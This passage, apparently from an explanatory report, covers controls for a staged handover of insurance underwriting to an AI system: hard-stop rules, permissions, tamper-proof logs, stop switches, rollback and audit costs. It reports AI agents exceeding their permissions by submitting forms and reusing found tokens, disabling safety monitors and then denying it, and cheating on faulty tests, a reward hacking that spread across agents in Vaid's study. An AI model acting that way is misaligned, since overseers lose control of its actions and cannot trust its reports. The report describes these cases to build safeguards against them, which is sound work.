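| 5 | None, since this is the last stage | The same triggers as in stage 4, or a late audit |

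The insurer receives 5,000 applications during three months of shadow running. If one in ten breaks a fixed rule, about 500 will be hard stops. If the system catches them all, the insurer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.6% of hard stops. The panel mostly reviews files on which the system and the underwriter disagreed, without knowing who gave which answer.

Claims data can help justify only the last step, and only weakly. If one customer in twenty claims each year, the 4,000 policies sold over the first year of the fourth stage will produce about 100 claims by the end of that year, because most will have been in force for only part of it. Chance alone could easily change that total by 20%. The data would therefore show a disastrous rise in claims, but not the 3.3% rise that would cancel a typical saving in expenses.

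A single agreement rate weights all disagreements equally. Doctronic, which uses AI to renew existing prescriptions in an earlier Utah pilot, grades each disagreement between its system and a physician by medical risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An insurer could grade disagreements by expected claims in dollars, so that a missed fryer counts for more than a slightly different deductible.

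Moving the system back a stage should also be easier than moving it forward. In the illustration, any senior underwriter can move it back at once, but moving it forward requires approval from both the head of underwriting and the chief risk officer, whose bonus doesn't depend on the savings. Utah has a similar check on Nolla. A physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board will oversee the prescription reviews.

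### AM Best's five risk factors

Imsirovic gave the NAIC group five factors for judging how much control a system needs: how important the decision is, how much the system can do on its own, whether the insurer can explain a result, how quickly the system can change, and how much the insurer depends on outsiders. According to the NAIC minutes, he offered them for discussion and said they don't change how AM Best rates insurers.

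The move from the third stage to the fourth mainly increases what the system can do on its own. The move to the fifth also makes its decisions more important, because the policies are larger. But the other three factors can change while the system stays in the same stage. If the vendor starts updating its model every month instead of every year, the insurer may need to go back to reviewing decisions before binding, even if the audits have found no problems.

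Imsirovic also described how pilots outgrow their controls. When a tool works, more people use it for more purposes, and the company realises only later that it hasn't updated the process around the tool. In the illustration, this could happen if a busy team began sending restaurant applications through the system for shops. To prevent this, the software that binds policies should reject any class of business not on the approved list.

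He wanted insurers to show that their controls work, since two companies with the same written policy can govern AI very differently. The small-business insurer could use these tests:

| Safeguard | Test |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Staff submit 300 altered applications that each break a rule, and the system refers them all |
| Tool permissions | A tester instructs the system to bind a $1.2 million shop, and the binding software refuses |
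| Logs | An employee from outside the team reconstructs the price of ten policies |
| Stop switch | Managers stop the system for a day, and underwriters handle the new applications |
| Safe version | Staff restore last month's version and rerun stored applications |
| Monitoring | Records show what the insurer changed after each alarm |

Imsirovic said that a dashboard is weak evidence that monitoring works if it never leads to any changes. He would look for cases where a company responded to a warning by adjusting a threshold, limiting a model's use or adding human review.

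### Rules that the model cannot override

*Governing the Edge* (Singh and Bhowmick, 2026) describes a prototype in which a series of AI agents underwrites commercial property and vehicles. Six of the prototype's ten rules stop an application and send it to a person. For property, these cover wood-frame buildings of more than three storeys, insured values above $10 million and residential buildings with more than four units. The other four rules only lower the system's confidence score, for example when a building is over 40 years old and has not been renovated.

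Ordinary program code checks the six hard stops, so a language model cannot override them. An application that fails any of them never reaches the pricing agent. In one test, a courier firm's main driver had a drunk-driving offence, a reckless-driving offence and an at-fault accident. A single language model that received the whole application missed this history and quoted $5,200. The prototype stopped the application and recommended declining it.

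The prototype stopped all six test applications that broke a hard-stop rule, and the single model stopped five. But across all 20 test applications, the single model made 15 correct decisions and the prototype 14. The prototype did worse on cases that required judgement, which it left to a small model running on the insurer's own computer. Six cases are few, and a system that misses 39% of hard stops would still catch all six about one time in twenty. One expert set the correct answers, and the test used made-up data in place of outside databases.

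Fixed rules also depend on the facts they receive. In the prototype, a language model reads the application and fills in the driver's number of violations, and the rule checks that number. If the model enters 0 instead of 3, the driver passes. The small-business insurer could require two independent sources for each fact behind a hard stop, such as the application and an inspection report, and refer the case if they conflict or either is blank.

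The prototype refers a case to a person if its confidence score is below 0.80. The score is a weighted average of three parts: how confident the agents are, how well they agree, and how well the case complies with the rules. Suppose a case scores 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 on these:

0.40 × 1.0 + 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.84

The application would go through without human review, even though the rules had raised a warning. The prototype got only two of the four test cases for low-confidence referral right. An insurer should therefore base referrals mainly on facts about the risk, and use the confidence score only to refer additional cases.

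### Permissions, logs and monitors

Imsirovic pointed out that looking up a building's age needs less control than changing someone's cover. He cited a review by the UK's AI Security Institute of more than 177,000 tools for AI agents. Over 16 months, tools that change something in an outside system rose from about a quarter to 65% of usage. The number of servers that could execute payments grew from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

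Recent incidents show why withholding a permission is more reliable than telling an AI system not to use it. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that testers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before submitting a form, but it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. Another model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in a property map's settings and used them to query the map's server directly.

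An underwriting system in shadow running should therefore have no access to any password that would let it bind a policy. In later stages, it can send a request to separate software that checks the class of business, the sum insured and the total exposure before binding the policy. If the system misinterprets its instructions, the separate software will still block the policy for the $1.2 million shop.

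The insurer also has to ensure that the AI system can't interfere with the tools that monitor it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* describes two cases from early October. One agent treated an instruction not to send chat messages as also covering safety notifications, and suppressed security alerts. The other removed a safety monitor while copying code and later wrongly said it had not. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that OpenAI had also seen several agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

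These cases came from coding tasks and tests, and Anthropic judged the impact of its own cases minimal. We can't tell from them how often an underwriting agent would do something similar, but they do show that an insurer can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did. A separate system should record every action, and the agent should be unable to edit the record.

For each application, the log should contain the documents as they arrived, the model version, its instructions, every database query and answer, the result of each rule, and the final terms. It should also include the model's actual outputs, because a language model may give a different answer when staff run it again. If the system keeps memory between applications, the log should include that too. Imsirovic noted that a policyholder may ask the insurer to correct or delete such information.

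Singh and Bhowmick's software sorts failures into eight categories. Five are technical: a timeout, an error from the model's provider, unreadable output, output in the wrong format and a failed tool. The other three are contradictory output, a missing required fact and a broken rule. All 20 test runs ran to completion, but six ended in the wrong decision. These categories help staff keep the system running, but the insurer still needs to audit the system's decisions to find out whether they are right. The insurer could add categories for wrong decisions, such as a misread fact, a misapplied guideline, a wrong price and a failure to refer.

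### Stopping the system and restoring an earlier version

A stop switch is useful only if someone can do the work afterwards. In the fifth stage, the system makes about 64 decisions each working day. Singh and Bhowmick put manual handling at about 40 minutes per application, so stopping the system would add about 43 hours of work a day, enough for about six underwriters. Mary Block, the Vermont regulator, suggested treating a shutdown like the loss of a key employee in an insurer's disaster planning. The insurer could borrow underwriters from other departments, warn brokers of delays and handle renewals first.

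Stopping only part of the system is often enough. If the problem is with bakeries, the insurer can send all bakery cases to underwriters and let the system continue with offices. Any reviewer should be able to stop the system, but only the person responsible for the stage should be able to restart it.

Restoring an earlier version requires the old model, instructions, guidelines and data connections, since a change in any of them may have caused the fault. An insurer that rents its model needs a contract that requires the vendor to keep the old version available, give notice of updates and allow testing. Imsirovic warned that such rights can be much harder to obtain than internal controls. US regulators may help, since a proposed framework described in PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* might require vendors to supply change logs and audit trails.

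After a vendor update, the small-business insurer reruns stored applications and the 300 altered ones. If the results are acceptable, the new version handles 5% of cases at first, which are reviewed before binding, and the old version handles the rest. To show the NAIC group what can happen without a staged release, Nevada regulator Gennady Stolyarov cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. It went out to the company's customers all at once in July 2024 and disabled the systems of airlines and other businesses.

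The insurer should decide in advance which other changes require a retest. These should include new instructions, tools or data sources, and a larger computing budget.

### Whether a critic agent is an independent check

Roy and Singh halved the number of wrong decisions by adding a second agent that criticises the first. An insurer might hope to replace some human reviews with such a critic, but a critic built on the same model as the first agent can miss the same problems.

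Agents working in groups can also copy each other's cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too.

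Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread. Of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, 59 went on to cheat, although the record nearly always labelled that cheat as rejected. The experiment doesn't show whether a reviewer that reads a record of accepted cheats would become more lenient.

Suppose a completeness check in the small-business insurer's system rejects any bakery application with a blank fryer field. One agent discovers that entering "no fryer" gets the application through. If other agents can see that file and that it was accepted, they may do the same. A critic might catch most of these entries, but there would be many more to catch.

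Vaid's experiments suggest some precautions. Of 68 single agents with an empty record whose instructions said that work passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and no such sentence. An insurer should therefore avoid telling its agents that complete applications go through automatically. In teams with one cheater, one warning from an honest agent reduced the number of agents who cheated from 61 of 80 to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. One warning did much less once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, since 82% of agents still cheated.

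Starting each application with a fresh agent should also help. When agents got a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the 70% figure fell to 39%.

The tasks were all programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. An insurer should therefore test its own combination of agents. Until then, it should not use a critic's approval of decisions as a reason to reduce human audits.

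### From one error to its causes and victims

Suppose that in the fourth stage of the handover, an auditor finds a fryer mentioned on page 9 of a bakery's inspection report. The system had classed the bakery as counter-service. The log shows that the document reader passed on only the first eight pages, because an update four weeks earlier had introduced a page limit.

The insurer first stops the system from deciding any case with a longer report, and then searches for similar cases. The system has made about 600 decisions since the update, 150 of them with reports of more than eight pages. Staff read the missing pages and find that they made no difference in 134 cases. Nine customers paid too little and four paid too much, because the missing pages described new wiring. The system also wrongly declined three applicants. With a 20% audit, the insurer had a 97% chance of sampling at least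 one of these 16 cases:

1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 97%

The insurer should also search other documents, since the same page limit may have cut off lists of past claims. It then has to find out why its retest missed the fault. If none of the stored applications had a long report, the insurer needs to add applications with long reports to the test set.

Anthropic took similar steps after its October disclosures. It cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards were reliable, and kept searching its records for more cases. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases. Engineers may have designed the tools with those cases in mind, so this is a minimum test. The insurer should also test its repaired document reader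 on long reports that the repair team hasn't seen.

How quickly the insurer finds an error affects what it can still correct. On July 18, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and the police say the company discovered it on September 28. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes the police as calling the delay unacceptable. If the insurer also took 72 days to discover the first mispriced bakery policy, it would miss the period of roughly 60 days in which many US states let an insurer cancel a new policy easily.

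### What the insurer can undo

| Error | What the insurer can usually still do | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Quote too low, not yet accepted | Withdraw it and send a new one | The broker's wasted time |
| Premium too low, cover in force | Reprice or cancel in the early period, or correct the price at renewal | Claims from losses that have already happened |
| Premium too high | Refund the difference with interest | The loss of customers who went elsewhere |
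| Cover missing from the policy | Add it, and backdate it if nothing has happened | A dispute if the loss came first |
| Wrongful refusal | Offer cover at the right price and correct its records | Time without insurance, and any loss during that time |

The insurer may choose not to use every power it has. If the bakery disclosed its fryer and the system failed to read page 9, cancelling the policy would punish the owner for the insurer's mistake. Unless the risk is unacceptable, the insurer could keep the price unchanged until renewal and ask the owner to install fire suppression in the meantime.

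Customers who overpaid should get refunds without having to complain, since few will know about the error. If a bakery paid the extra 10% for old wiring that it had already replaced, it paid $3,520 instead of $3,200, and the insurer owes it $320. A baker whom the system wrongly declined may have bought cover elsewhere for $3,900. The insurer could offer her a policy for $3,200 and pay her the $700 difference. Compensating all seven people would cost about $3,400, while rereading 150 files at $60 an hour costs about $6,000.

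The hardest case is a baker who went without cover and then had a fire. The law may not require the insurer to pay anything, and the loss could be hundreds of thousands of dollars. The insurer should decide before launch who will consider such claims and what they may offer. Utah provides a precedent outside insurance, where the state can include restitution to users in its agreements with AI companies, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

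The person answerable for the stage should get the report on the error within a day. The chief risk officer, the actuaries and the vendor should get it once the cause is known. The reinsurer and the regulator may also need it, depending on the treaty and state law. The NAIC draft of August 2026 includes questions about how insurers find and resolve errors and how they assess whether a system's actions are reversible. An insurer would answer both better with a file on the missing pages, including the 150 cases and the refunds, than with a written policy.

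### The pressure to advance and the cost of audits

Stages create an expectation that the system will move through them. In July 2026, physicians were still reviewing every renewal by Doctronic's system, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. Physicians had agreed with 91% of the system's recommended renewals in the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That is below the 95% that Nolla must reach, though the standard in Doctronic's agreement may be different.

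Utah's medical licensing board warned that the Doctronic pilot put residents at risk. The state kept the pilot going but removed two drugs from it. Early in the pilot, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases. An insurer could face the same problem, since it can't measure most of the savings until the system makes decisions without review. Managers may then argue for moving to the next stage to find out whether the project is worthwhile.

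The cost of audits adds to this pressure. An insurer saves $40 on each decision that no underwriter handles, assuming 40 minutes per file at $60 an hour. Suppose it audits 1,600 files a year, asks a panel of three to price 200 files, pays for 400 inspections at $150 each, and employs one person full-time to monitor the system.

| | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by the system | 8,000 | 16,000 |
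| Underwriting time saved | $320,000 | $640,000 |
| Audited files | $64,000 | $64,000 |
| Blind panel | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Inspections | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Monitoring | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Left before software costs | $52,000 | $372,000 |

The first three stages cost more than they save, because the insurer pays for the system while its underwriters still handle every file. The checks use up 84% of the saving in the fourth stage and 42% in the fifth. Moving from the fourth stage to the fifth would increase the net saving about sevenfold, which gives managers a strong reason to interpret doubtful evidence favourably.

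The result depends a lot on how long a file takes. If it takes two hours, the median that Roy and Singh used, the checks use up 46% of the saving in the fourth stage and 23% in the fifth. The insurer could then afford to stay in the fourth stage indefinitely. It should work out whether it can do so before the handover starts, because stopping at the fourth stage is expensive if the budget assumes the fifth. Faster quotes may also bring in business that this calculation leaves out.

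Cutting the audits is a risky way to improve these figures, because an audit's precision depends mainly on how many files it covers and much less on their share of the total. So 1,600 files can be enough for both 8,000 and 16,000 decisions. An insurer with only 2,000 applications a year would have to audit most of them to get similar precision, so it would save almost nothing by letting the system bind policies. It might do better to keep its underwriters and use the system to prepare their files.
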